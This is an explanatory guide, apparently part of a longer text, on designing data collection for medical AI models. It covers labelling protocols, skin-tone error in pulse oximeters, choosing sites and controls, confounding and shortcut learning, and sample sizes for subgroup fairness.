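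Removing group membership from the data can make the problem more confusing. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will learn to predict the average, about 44%, for everyone. That is higher than group B's recorded rate, so a team that trusted the records would lower the prediction for group B, moving it further from the true 50%. To find the true rate, the team needs a source independent of those doctors, such as a test given to everyone in a sample. Researchers sometimes add errors like these to a dataset on purpose to measure the damage, but a team planning data collection can prevent some of them.

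### A labelling protocol

How much it helps to have several people label the same records depends on how they work. Suppose two labellers each miss 20% of the cases in group B, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will miss the same case 4% of the time, and they will disagree on another 32% of cases. If a third person of equal skill settles the disagreements, that person will get a fifth of them wrong, which adds 6.4 points and brings the total missed to 10.4%, about half of what one labeller would miss. A better-informed third person who misses only 5% would bring the total down to 5.6%.

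None of this helps if the two labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose both learned to recognise a disease from the symptoms typical of men. They would miss the same women without disagreeing, so the third person would never see those records. The original 20% error would remain despite excellent agreement between the labellers.

A protocol that guards against both problems could run as follows:

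1. Write a definition for each label, with examples of borderline cases, and try the list of categories on a few dozen people.
2. Hold a joint session in which the labellers work through practice records and discuss their differences.
3. Have at least two people label every record independently, without seeing each other's answers or the output of any model.
4. Send disagreements to a more experienced person, and keep the original answers as well as the final one.
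5. After the first batch, calculate agreement separately for each subgroup, and revise the definitions if it is low anywhere.
6. Check a random sample of the records on which the labellers agreed, using a better test or a labeller from another hospital.

Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, which rated public collections of abdominal scans for risk of bias. Three evaluators held a calibration session and then rated each dataset independently, and a fourth reviewer resolved conflicts in consultation with a radiologist. They judged the datasets by similar standards, rating the risk of labelling bias low if at least two people reviewed the labels and experts validated all of them, and high if software produced the labels without a reported check against expert work. They also found that 51% of the cases in the 45 collections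 were reused. This is a reason to label scans carefully the first time, because a labelling error can carry over into later datasets unless someone labels the scan again.

Step 5 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because high overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a smaller group. Two labellers could agree on 90% of 1,000 records by agreeing on 837 of 900 from group A (93%) but only 63 of 100 from group B (63%). The labels for group B would be barely usable despite the respectable overall figure. Agreement also varied widely in Danaei and colleagues' own ratings, this time between categories of bias. Their overall Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.727, but it ranged from 0.820 for one category down to 0.199 for another.

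A measure of labeller agreement that corrects for chance matters most for rare conditions. Two labellers who each marked 2% of records as ill at random would agree on about 96% of them, because both would mark nearly every record as healthy.

Step 1 would have helped the Spanish researchers studying hearing loss. They classified participants' occupations with a standard list that had no category for homemakers. When the researchers added one, 35% of the women and none of the men belonged in it, Arias-Duart and colleagues report. Until then, these women had the wrong occupation or none, in a study where exposure to noise at work matters.

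Step 6 addresses the habits of a single hospital. Doctors who trained and work together share thresholds for diagnosing disease, and Arias-Duart and colleagues warn that labels reflecting one hospital's diagnostic style may not hold elsewhere. Abràmoff and colleagues call such regional habits "vernacular medicine" and worry that AI will turn them into "vernacular AI". High agreement inside the hospital can't reveal the problem, and may even result from these shared habits. The easiest check is to send the same hundred records to clinicians at a place where the model will be used. If their answers differ systematically, the team has to decide whose definition the model should learn and state it in the protocol.

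### An instrument that misreads some patients

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Manufacturers calibrate it by comparing its readings with blood samples from volunteers. *Equity-Driven Sensing System for Measuring Skin Tone–Calibrated Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation (OptoBeat)* quotes a 2020 finding by Sjoding and colleagues that oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Melanin absorbs some of the light, and calibration with too few dark-skinned volunteers may have left the devices tuned to lighter skin.

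The history of testing makes that explanation plausible. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* reviewed eight laboratory studies from 1976 to 2023, with 438 healthy volunteers in total, and only three of the studies assessed skin tone. The problem persists in devices on sale. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, researchers tested eleven popular models on 34 volunteers while lowering their blood oxygen under controlled conditions. Five models exceeded the acceptable error, and nine performed worse in people with the darkest skin than in those with the lightest.

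The usual measure of error helps to hide this. It is the root mean square difference between the oximeter's reading and the blood sample, over n pairs:

$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{reading}_i - \text{blood sample}_i)^2}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a reading two points too high counts the same as one two points too low. A device that read two points high in everyone with dark skin and two points low in everyone else would have an error of 2 by this measure, within the American limit of 3. But a reading of 92 would mean a true value of 90 in a patient with dark skin and 94 in any other patient. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a British study of devices for home use, found that the measure was insensitive to differences by skin tone that could matter clinically.

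The oximeter reading usually becomes one of a medical AI model's inputs. Enrolling more patients with dark skin can sometimes help the model partly correct for the error. If the dataset records skin tone and the outcome doesn't depend on the oximeter (death, for example), a model trained on enough patients can learn that a reading of 93 is more worrying in some people than in others. Without a record of skin tone, it will struggle to learn this. If the outcome is low oxygen as measured by the oximeter, the same error is in both the input and the label, and the model will learn to repeat it. Where the error varies unpredictably from person to person, the model can't recover the lost information, and the loss appears as noise.

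*Going beyond the means* raises the concern that similar faults may affect infrared thermometers, and optical instruments generally, because melanin affects how tissue absorbs light. A team should therefore find out who took part in each instrument's calibration and, before enrolling anyone, take some paired measurements with a more accurate method in each subgroup.

### The proposed American tests for oximeters

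The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has drafted a much stricter test that data teams can borrow from. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA asked for a study of at least 10 people, MedTech Dive reports. Two of them, or 15% of the sample if that was more, had to have dark skin, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*. The international standard also calls for only 10 people and has no skin tone requirement.

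FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft dated 7 January of that year, recommends the following for a laboratory study:

- At least 150 healthy adults, and at least 3,000 pairs of readings and blood samples, with 20 or more pairs from each person.
- Blood oxygen levels spread across the range from 70% to 100%, since errors tend to be larger at low levels.
- Three groups defined by the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades on which 10 is the darkest. The groups cover shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, and each must supply at least a quarter of the participants.
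- At least half of the darkest group with an individual typology angle of −50° or lower. A colour-measuring instrument provides this figure, and lower values mean darker skin.
- At least 40% men and 40% women within each group.

In a study of 150 people, at least 38 would have to come from the darkest group, and at least 19 of those would have to meet the stricter instrument-based limit. The stricter limit prevents a manufacturer from filling the group with people at its lighter end. It also guards against errors in judging skin colour by eye. In the test of eleven oximeters, a visual scale often classed participants as having dark skin when the instrument did not.

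None of this was in force by late 2026. The document is a draft, and even a final version would be a recommendation that manufacturers could meet in other ways. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page says the draft will replace the 2013 guidance only once it is final. In October 2026 the agency published its priorities for the coming year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the oximeter guidance was on the second-tier list, of documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Teams should therefore not assume that an oximeter on sale has passed the stricter test.

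Passing the laboratory test would not show how well an oximeter works in intensive care, where patients often have poorer circulation than healthy volunteers, which also degrades the readings. A team can collect the missing data in a hospital by storing the oximeter reading whenever staff draw arterial blood for other reasons, along with the times of the reading and the blood draw. The team also needs a method for assessing skin tone, but *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on one. Using both a visual scale and an instrument, as the FDA proposes, lets others compare results whichever method they prefer. Race is a poor substitute, because people of the same race vary widely in skin tone.

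### One device or several

An instrument that is accurate for everyone can still limit where a model works. In the Spanish hearing study, most participants had cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly) from a single manufacturer. Arias-Duart and colleagues caution that the study's findings on quality of life and cognitive improvement may not apply to people with other implants. Recruiting more patients from the same clinic would probably have added more people with the same device.

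Danaei and colleagues rate a collection of scans as low risk on equipment if it covers several manufacturers and varied settings, and as high risk if it comes from one model of scanner or only from high-end research machines. That standard suits public datasets, which people anywhere may use. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients and its own scanner gains consistency from a single device, at least until it replaces the scanner. The choice follows from the intended use:

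| Situation | Choice of device |
|---|---|
| The model will run on one known device | Standardise on that device |
| The model will run in many hospitals | Vary on purpose, covering the makes and ages of equipment in those hospitals |
| The measurement defines the label | Standardise, or the meaning of the label will change between sites |
| The device misreads one subgroup | Replace it, or add a reference measurement for a sample of every subgroup |

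Using a variety of instruments helps only if they are mixed across outcomes and subgroups. If a team scans 100 ill patients on the hospital's machine and 100 healthy volunteers on a research machine, a model could separate the two groups perfectly by recognising the machine, and would be useless anywhere else. Scanning 50 ill and 50 healthy people on each machine removes that shortcut. Also, if all the rural patients come from a clinic with an old scanner, nobody can later tell whether a performance gap is due to the patients or the scanner.

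Each extra device also leaves fewer patients per device. With five scanners and only 20 patients on each, a model would have little chance to learn what scans from different devices have in common, and the team would have little chance to compare its accuracy between them. A team with a small budget might choose the two or three devices that differ most, keep everything else the same (the patient's position, the settings, the order of the tests) and measure perhaps 20 people on every device in one visit. These measurements show how much the devices' results differ for the same person, but they are useful only if the team also records which device produced each one, including its model and software version.

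## Choosing sites, eligibility criteria and comparison groups

After choosing what to measure and with which devices, a team has to decide whom to measure. It starts with the target population, the people the model will score once it is in use. A useful description covers who they are, where they will be, and what stage of care they will have reached. For a model that detects Parkinson's disease, "people with Parkinson's disease" is a poor description because most of the people it scores won't have the disease. "Adults over 55 in this region's public clinics whose family doctor suspects Parkinson's" is much better because the team can go to those clinics and count them.

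Developers can easily overlook the point in care where a tool will be used. Abràmoff and colleagues give the example of a tool that developers build and test on people with ready access to care, but that a health service uses to screen a whole community. If the tool finds 90% of cases among people who attend a clinic, but a third of people with the disease never attend one, it finds only 60% of cases in the community. Abràmoff and colleagues call the 60% figure population-achieved sensitivity, and a study that recruits only in clinics cannot measure it.

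### How eligibility rules shrink the population

Every rule about who can take part removes some of the target population, and the losses add up. Take an invented Parkinson's study in a region where 1,000 people fit the description above:

| Rule | People left | Of whom over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the target population) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| Lives near one of two city hospitals | 600 | 220 (37%) |
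| Speaks the national language fluently | 540 | 200 (37%) |
| Has no other serious illness | 320 | 80 (25%) |
| Can attend a four-hour weekday visit | 200 | 30 (15%) |

Each of these rules looks reasonable, but together they cut the share of people over 75 from 40% to 15%. Recruiting for twice as long would bring in more people without changing that share.

The people who remain can also differ in their disease. Kazmi, Imran and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience*, point out that diabetic eye disease often looks different in rural patients, who have had less prior care and fewer visits to eye specialists. A model trained on city patients may therefore have had few examples of the rural pattern to learn from. Private hospitals, like the one in the Spanish project on diseases of ageing, typically treat people with higher incomes or better insurance.

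Language requirements matter most when the data contain speech. *Evaluating Listening Performance for COVID-19 Detection by Clinicians and Machine Learning* compared doctors with a model at recognising the infection from recordings, all in English, so it is unknown how well either would do in another language. For blood tests or scans, a translated consent form and an interpreter usually make a language requirement unnecessary.

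Researchers often exclude people with other illnesses to get a cleaner comparison, but the clinic will not exclude them. A simple check is to ask whether the clinic would refuse to run the model on such a patient. If it wouldn't, the rule needs some other justification, such as the patient's safety. Long visits exclude people without any written rule, since those who lose pay by missing work may never reply to the invitation. (Outreach and travel support, covered under recruitment, can win some of them back.)

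### Consecutive, case-control and enriched samples

In consecutive enrolment, the team enrols everyone who arrives at the chosen point in care, or a random sample of them, and then finds out who has the disease. The sample resembles the people the model will score, including those who are hard to diagnose. This is slow when the disease is rare. If 2% of arrivals have the disease, the team has to enrol about 5,000 people to find 100 cases.

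Studying consecutive groups of patients is quite achievable where a service already records everyone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* assessed 13 studies, ten of which used consecutive groups from the screened population. Its reviewers rated two others at high risk of bias because their enriched or convenience samples left out a sizeable share of routine screens.

In case-control sampling, the team recruits people whose diagnosis is already known, for example 100 with the disease and 100 without it. The two groups often come from different places. This method is quick and cheap, but the team chose the proportion of ill people, so the data can't show how often the model would be correct when it flags a patient in the clinic.

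A nested case-control design keeps much of the saving and avoids that problem. The team first defines a group of patients with a suspected disease and establishes the true diagnosis for all of them. It then takes the expensive measurement from every patient who has the disease and a random sample of those who don't. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tried this on 1,295 consecutive patients whose family doctors suspected a blood clot in a leg vein. Of these, 289 had a clot. A blood test was abnormal in 271 of the patients with a clot and in 621 of the other 1,006, so 30% of abnormal results were correct.

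The researchers then kept all 289 cases but only 289 randomly chosen controls, of whom about 178 had an abnormal result. Taken at face value, this sample suggests that 60% of abnormal results are correct. But each control stands for 3.48 people (1,006 divided by 289), and with that weight the answer returns to 30%:

$$\frac{271}{271 + 3.48 \times 178} \approx 0.30$$

A model trained on the half-and-half sample without weights will likewise predict risks that are too high for the clinic. A team that enriches its data with rare cases, or with patients from a small subgroup, should therefore record what fraction of each group it sampled, because nobody can correct for the enrichment later without those fractions.

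### Why case-control samples flatter a model

Even with the right weights, a sample can make the task too easy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says that case-control studies tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". Doctors rarely need help telling those two groups apart. The article cites a review of 184 studies of diagnostic tests, in which case-control designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio, a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, threefold. For a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, that is equivalent to reporting about 87% for each.

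*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) isolated the effect of the choice of controls by testing four AI models on the same 200 chest X-rays of people with tuberculosis. The models had to distinguish these first from 800 X-rays of healthy people, then from 800 X-rays of people with other illnesses. All four had a lower AUC in the second test, by 0.075 to 0.306. On images from two Vietnamese hospitals, the three models built for medicine did worse than chance at separating tuberculosis from pneumonia or lung tumours, because they tended to give the other disease the higher tuberculosis score.

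The best controls are therefore people whom a doctor suspected of having the disease but who did not have it. Public datasets often lack them. Danaei and colleagues rated 22 of the larger collections of abdominal scans on this point and put 15 at high risk of bias, meaning that many of the conditions a doctor has to rule out were missing or that the only comparisons were normal scans.

### When cases and controls come from different places

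Early COVID-19 research shows the danger of taking positive and negative cases from different sources. Hospitals had few chest X-rays of the new disease to share, so researchers gathered positive images from publications and websites and took negative ones from existing collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive X-rays from scattered sources and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their models did well on new images from the same mixture but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain.

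The models had partly learned to recognise where an image came from. For example, radiographers place a small marker on an X-ray to show left or right, and the marker's style differed between the two sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one.

*COVID-19 Detection Through Transfer Learning Using Multimodal Imaging Data* reports unrealistically high accuracy with one curated set of negative images, so the team switched to a set that looked more like their positive images. Matching images by appearance removes the differences a person can see, but a model may use others. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, but models trained on it still did poorly on outside images. Its negative images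 came from one hospital and its positive images from several, over different periods.

Analysis can't correct a dataset in which every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. Some training methods teach a model to ignore the source of an image, but with such data the model would also learn to ignore the disease. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a later systematic review that judged the COVID-19 imaging models it covered to have no potential clinical use.

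A carefully planned collection can have the same fault. The British government wanted to know whether AI could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or a spoken sentence, and it recruited volunteers by two routes. One was the national testing service, which mostly tested people with symptoms, and the other was a survey of randomly chosen residents. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, give the counts up to November 2021:

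| Route | Infected | Not infected | Had symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing service | 13,035 | 962 | 95% |
| Random survey | 164 | 22,857 | 22% |

Labelling every participant from the testing service "infected" and every participant from the survey "not infected" would have been correct for 97% of them. A recording can reveal a cough or a blocked nose, though not the recruitment route directly, and symptoms were much more closely linked to infection in this dataset than in the general public.

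*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) analysed the full set of 67,842 people. The best audio model had an AUC of 0.846 when the data were split at random, but only 0.619 when infected and uninfected people were matched on recruitment route, age band, sex and main symptoms. In a test set designed to resemble the general population, a model using only a symptom questionnaire and basic personal details did slightly better than the audio model (0.757 against 0.733).

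Pigoli and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how people were invited. At first, people who used the testing service received an invitation to the study only after a positive result, and people with symptoms who tested negative joined much less often. The researchers advise future teams to monitor such imbalances during data collection and recruit more people from the underrepresented groups.

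### How far age alone can go

The Spanish project had a similar problem with age. Arias-Duart and colleagues explain that its controls were younger than its patients because older people without the diseases were hard to find. In the Parkinson's study, the median age rose with severity, from 64 in the mildest group to 71.5 and then 75, so a model could grade the disease partly by estimating age. In the hearing study, the controls tended to be better educated than the other participants, and better-educated people often have quieter workplaces. Ignoring this could lead to the wrong conclusion about what had damaged people's hearing.

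A short calculation shows how much an age gap can distort the results. Suppose the controls are 60 years old on average and the patients 72, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 8 years, which means that about two thirds of each group are within 8 years of its average. The AUC of age alone is the probability that a randomly chosen patient is older than a randomly chosen control. The patient is 12 years older on average, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²), or 11.3 years. If ages follow a bell curve:

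$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{72 - 60}{\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.06) \approx 0.86$$

Φ(1.06) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point 1.06 standard deviations above its mean. A model given only dates of birth would thus score 0.86, which many papers would report as a success. An age gap of only 4 years would still give 0.64.

In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) trained a large neural network to detect Parkinson's from the voices of 253 people in a public North American dataset. The network reached an AUC of 0.843, while age alone reached 0.875. Trainees with no experience of voice research had spotted the age gap between people with and without Parkinson's within hours at a summer school. Yet none of the 13 published studies of voice and Parkinson's that the researchers checked had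 compared its model with one that used only age and sex.

Before training a complex model, a team can check whether its recruitment has made patients and controls artificially easy to tell apart. After enrolling the first hundred or so participants, it can fit a simple model to age, sex and recruitment site, without the clinical measurements. If that model separates patients from controls much better than it would among real clinic patients, the team should change how it recruits controls. Age is a real risk factor for Parkinson's, so a model may legitimately use some separation by age, but not the extra separation that recruitment creates.

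### Matching, restriction and adjustment

Matching means enrolling, for each patient, a control with the same characteristics, such as age band, sex and hospital. Restriction means enrolling only people within a range where both patients and controls are plentiful. Adjustment means enrolling people as they come and correcting for differences between patients and controls in the analysis, for example by giving more weight to older controls, who are rarer.

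| Method | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Slower recruitment, or discarded participants if done afterwards | Characteristics nobody thought to match on |
| Restriction | No evidence about people outside the range | A target population wider than the range |
| Adjustment | Less precise results, because a few people carry large weights | Groups that don't overlap; characteristics nobody recorded |

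Matching participants during recruitment wastes much less data than matching them afterwards. In the age example, with 200 patients and 200 controls, about 100 patients but only about 13 controls would be over 72. Pairing people of the same age after enrolment would give at most about 91 pairs, so more than 200 of the 400 people examined would go unused. When Pigoli and colleagues matched their test set on nine characteristics, they kept 1,968 of its 11,121 recordings.

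Shukla and colleagues applied several of these remedies to the voice data. Restricting the comparison to people aged 60 to 80 left 129 of the 253 participants. The AUC then fell to 0.568 for age alone and 0.787 for the neural network, which suggests that the voice carries some sign of the disease. Matching Americans in that age range on age and sex left only 28 pairs, with an AUC of 0.760. The researchers had to leave out the 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's comparison because all of them were patients, so the effect of the disease could not be separated from that of the country. Their most cautious estimate, for Americans aged 60 to 80, was 0.726.

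Matched data also show only what the recordings add when patients and controls are of the same age and sex. In the clinic, age and sex differ between the groups, and the model may use them. A sensible compromise is to take controls from the same clinics as the patients, match them loosely on age band and sex, and record any other variables that might matter for adjustment. The team can then test the finished model on a consecutive sample.

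### Choosing hospitals

Many medical datasets come from one hospital because that is where the researchers work. Of the 45 public collections of abdominal scans that Danaei and colleagues reviewed, 24 list a single centre, 14 list several and 7 don't give the number. About three quarters of the collections came from North America and Europe. Where scans come from affects which forms of a disease a model is trained on. The liver cancer scans in the review came mostly from Western patients, in whom the cancer usually develops in a scarred liver. In sub-Saharan Africa and parts of East Asia, it often arises without scarring, in younger people, and looks different on a scan.

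A single hospital is a reasonable choice if the model will only serve that hospital, and it can also suit a narrow purpose. One of the three collections with the lowest overall risk of bias consists of scans of children from a single American centre. For wider use, the team should list what varies across the places where the model will work, such as rural or urban setting, public or private funding, and specialist or general care, and choose hospitals that cover those differences.

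As with scanners, adding hospitals helps only if each one supplies both patients and controls. Here are two invented plans with the same hospitals and the same totals:

| Hospital | Plan A: ill / not ill | Plan B: ill / not ill |
|---|---|---|
| University hospital | 130 / 20 | 60 / 60 |
| Town hospital | 15 / 65 | 50 / 50 |
| Rural hospital | 5 / 65 | 40 / 40 |
| Correct guesses from the hospital alone | 87% | 50% |

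The proportion of ill people should be similar at every hospital, though it doesn't have to be half. Consecutive enrolment rarely produces that, because specialist hospitals see sicker people. A team can sample different fractions of the uninfected or healthy patients at each hospital and record those fractions. It should also calculate the AUC separately within each hospital, since recognising the hospital can't raise the AUC when everyone in the comparison attends the same one.

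### Reserving whole hospitals for testing

Developers usually test a model on a randomly held-out fifth or so of the patients. Those patients come from the same hospitals as the rest, so any shortcut that worked in training also works in the test. When Akhtar and colleagues trained a model on one tuberculosis collection, its AUC was 0.999 on held-out images from that collection and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. Removing images that looked like possible duplicates narrowed the gap but did not close it.

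Internal testing can't show which of two models will perform better at other sites. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes two models for detecting a weakly pumping heart, one from Boston and one from Tokyo. Both had an AUC of 0.914 in internal testing, but in external testing one reached 0.905 and the other 0.856.

Cut-offs also transfer poorly between datasets. Akhtar and colleagues chose a cut-off for each of their four original models that detected 95% of tuberculosis cases in one dataset, then applied it to four others. The cut-offs still detected 95% of cases in only 4 of 16 tests.

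The team should therefore choose one or more hospitals for testing before enrolment begins, and keep their data away from the people who build the model. Each test hospital needs both patients and controls, and should differ from the training hospitals in ways that the target population does. Reserving these hospitals early also prevents accidental overlap between training and test data, which is a risk with public datasets. Danaei and colleagues warn that many abdominal scans appear in more than one collection, so a researcher who trains on one collection and tests on another may be testing on the same scans.

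Testing on a reserved hospital won't reveal every shortcut. Pigoli and colleagues built a demanding test set that included every recording from certain areas and from speakers of certain first languages. A simple audio model scored 0.80 on a random test set and 0.73 on this one, but only 0.60 once they also matched people on symptoms and other characteristics. The link between symptoms and infection was much the same in the new places, so symptoms still worked as a shortcut there. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about X-rays, where a model can recognise a patient's sex or position at any hospital. The simple comparison with age, sex and recruitment route is therefore worth repeating on the reserved data.

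The main drawback of reserving a hospital for testing is that its patients contribute nothing to training. If the team later adds that hospital's data to the training set, it will need another hospital for the next test. A team with only three hospitals can instead train on two and test on the third, rotating through all three, but once it has used those results to improve the model, none of the three is new to the model.

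## Setting the sample size for each group

A test at a reserved hospital can reveal a performance gap only if the hospital supplies enough patients from each subgroup. The team needs some patients from each subgroup to train a model that works well for them, and others, kept out of training, to measure how well the finished model works for that subgroup. The two sample sizes come from different calculations, and a plan that gives only a total for the whole study may not include enough patients for either purpose.

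### How many patients it takes to measure accuracy

Suppose a team expects its model to detect about 85% of cases in a subgroup and wants to measure that sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Only patients with the condition count, so the team first works out how many of those it needs. In about 95% of studies, the measured sensitivity falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, and with n cases the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / n). Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

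$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

If 10% of people in the subgroup have the condition, the team has to enrol 1,960 subgroup members to find 196 cases. If the subgroup makes up 8% of the target population and the team enrols people as they arrive, it needs 1,960 / 0.08 = 24,500 people in all. That total gives 196 subgroup cases only on average, so about half of such studies would end with fewer by chance.

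| Margin on a sensitivity near 85% | Cases in the subgroup | People from the subgroup (10% have the condition) | People in all (subgroup is 8% of the sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | 490 | 6,125 |
| ±7 points | 100 | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 1,960 | 24,500 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 5,450 | 68,125 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. The team also has to guess the sensitivity in advance, and without a pilot the safe guess is 50% because it gives the largest sample size (385 cases for a margin of 5 points). Measuring specificity requires few, if any, extra people when the condition is uncommon. The same 1,960 people include 1,764 without the condition, enough to measure a specificity of 85% to within 1.7 points.

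Even very large studies can have too few positive cases in their subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared AI with human readers in 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Among the 83 positive cases with unspecified ethnicity, sensitivity was 6 percentage points lower with AI. The interval for that difference ran from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher, so the true gap could be serious or nonexistent.

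Most developers of commercial products never publish results by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products, only 14% of which gave results by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. A model can perform very badly on a small group with little effect on its overall result. If the group supplies 8% of the cases, a model could miss all of them and still reach an overall sensitivity of 85% by detecting 92.4% of the rest.

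### What stratified recruitment saves

Stratified recruitment means setting a target for each subgroup in advance and closing enrolment for that subgroup once it reaches the target. In the example, the team would enrol 1,960 people from the small group and 1,960 from everyone else, 3,920 in total instead of 24,500. Estimates for the small group would be just as precise, with 84% fewer scans, visits and reference tests.

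Oversampling a small group reduces the number of examinations, but staff still have to find the group's members. To find 1,960 people from a group that makes up 8% of arrivals, staff may have to ask 24,500 people which group they belong to, unless they recruit where the group is more common. Asking takes a minute, while an examination with a reference test may take half a day.

Like an enriched sample, a stratified one needs weights before it can give overall figures. Suppose the model detects 90% of cases in the large group and 80% in the small one. Pooling the two equal samples gives 85%, which is not the sensitivity that the clinic would see. To recover that figure, the team weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. People in the large group count 0.92 / 0.50 = 1.84 times, and people in the small group 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16 times. If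 the condition is equally common in both groups:

$$0.92 \times 90\% + 0.08 \times 80\% = 89.2\%$$

Weighting makes overall figures somewhat less precise. The 3,920 people give only about as much precision as 2,300 people drawn at random, because the 1,960 in the small group carry so little weight. That is rarely a problem, since overall figures are the easiest to estimate. The team needs to know the population shares, which it can take from a census or the hospital's own records, and it should keep them with the data.

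### Detecting a gap, and showing that there isn't one

An estimated gap in sensitivity between two groups is less certain than either group's sensitivity because it combines the errors of both estimates. With 196 cases in each group, the team knows each sensitivity to within 5 points but the gap only to within about 7. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) therefore bases the sample size on the probability of detecting a gap that really exists. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 75% requires about 250 cases in each group. Detecting a drop from 85% to 80% with the same probability requires about 900, which means recruiting about 9,000 people per group if 10% have the condition.

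Studies that fall short of such numbers often find no statistically significant gap, and readers may take that as good news. *P-WIN deployment* evaluated a model that warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit, and reported that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups" because no difference was significant. The model's sensitivity was 83% for White patients and 57% for Black patients. The interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, which implies roughly 15 to 20 events. A 26-point gap is alarming if it is real, but the study was too small to show whether it was.

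*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the general point that a subgroup can have too few cases for any result to show whether a model performs worse in it. For example, if a model detects 60% of cases elsewhere and does equally well in a subgroup with three cases, it would still miss all three about 6% of the time by chance.

In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose reversing the burden of proof. A study team states in advance how large a difference it would accept, and concludes that the model performs equally well only if the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. By default, a small study then fails to show equal performance. Their example accepts any ratio between the two groups' sensitivities from 0.80 to 1.25. If the smaller group is a quarter of the sample, a quarter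 of patients have the condition and the true sensitivity is 75% in both groups, a team needs about 1,200 people for an 80% chance of showing equality. It needs 2,600 if the smaller group is only a tenth of the sample, and 900 if the groups are the same size. The rarity of the condition matters more than the relative size of the groups. At a prevalence of 1%, the team needs 30,700 people.

Those numbers look modest only because the margin is wide. The margin comes from an American hiring guideline, and Watson and colleagues say a clinical team should set its own. Suppose a model detects 75% of cases in one group and 90% in the other. The ratio is 0.83, which is inside the margin, although the model misses cases 2.5 times as often in the first group. Comparing the rates of missed cases would reveal this difference, but would require about 11,100 people instead of the 1,200 needed to compare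 sensitivities. Narrowing the margin on sensitivity to between 0.90 and 1.11 would require about 4.5 times as many people as the original margin.

### How many patients it takes to train a model

Training on more patients from a group reduces the variance of the model's predictions for that group, which in Chen and colleagues' scheme is the error that comes from which patients happen to be sampled. Suppose a model has to learn the risk of a single group with no other information, and the true risk is 20%. Statisticians work with the log-odds, the logarithm of risk / (1 − risk), because it behaves more evenly than the risk itself. Each patient contributes 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 units of information about the log-odds. With 40 patients, the variance of the estimate is 1 / (40 × 0.16) = 0.156, and converting back to risks gives a 95% interval from 10% to 35%. With 640 patients, 16 times as many,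 the interval runs from 17% to 23%, about a quarter as wide.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, which first circulated as a preprint in 2024, extend this to models with several predictors. Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, is the amount that a dataset reveals about a model's coefficients. It splits neatly into the information from one average patient and the number of patients, so a team can calculate the first part once and then try any sample size:

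$$\text{variance of a person's predicted log-odds} = \frac{1}{n}\; x\, I^{-1} x^{\top}$$

Here n is the number of patients in training, I is the information from one average patient, and x is the list of the person's characteristics. An unusual combination of characteristics makes the product larger, and so the prediction less certain. The team can do all of this before enrolling anyone:

1. Choose the core predictors, meaning those that earlier research or clinicians consider important. Add characteristics such as sex and ethnicity if the team plans to check fairness across them.
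2. Describe how these characteristics occur together in the target population, from a pilot, an existing dataset, or a simulated one that matches published tables.
3. Write down a provisional formula for the risk. An earlier model is the best source. Failing that, the team assumes an overall risk, an AUC and the relative importance of each predictor, and software finds a formula that fits.
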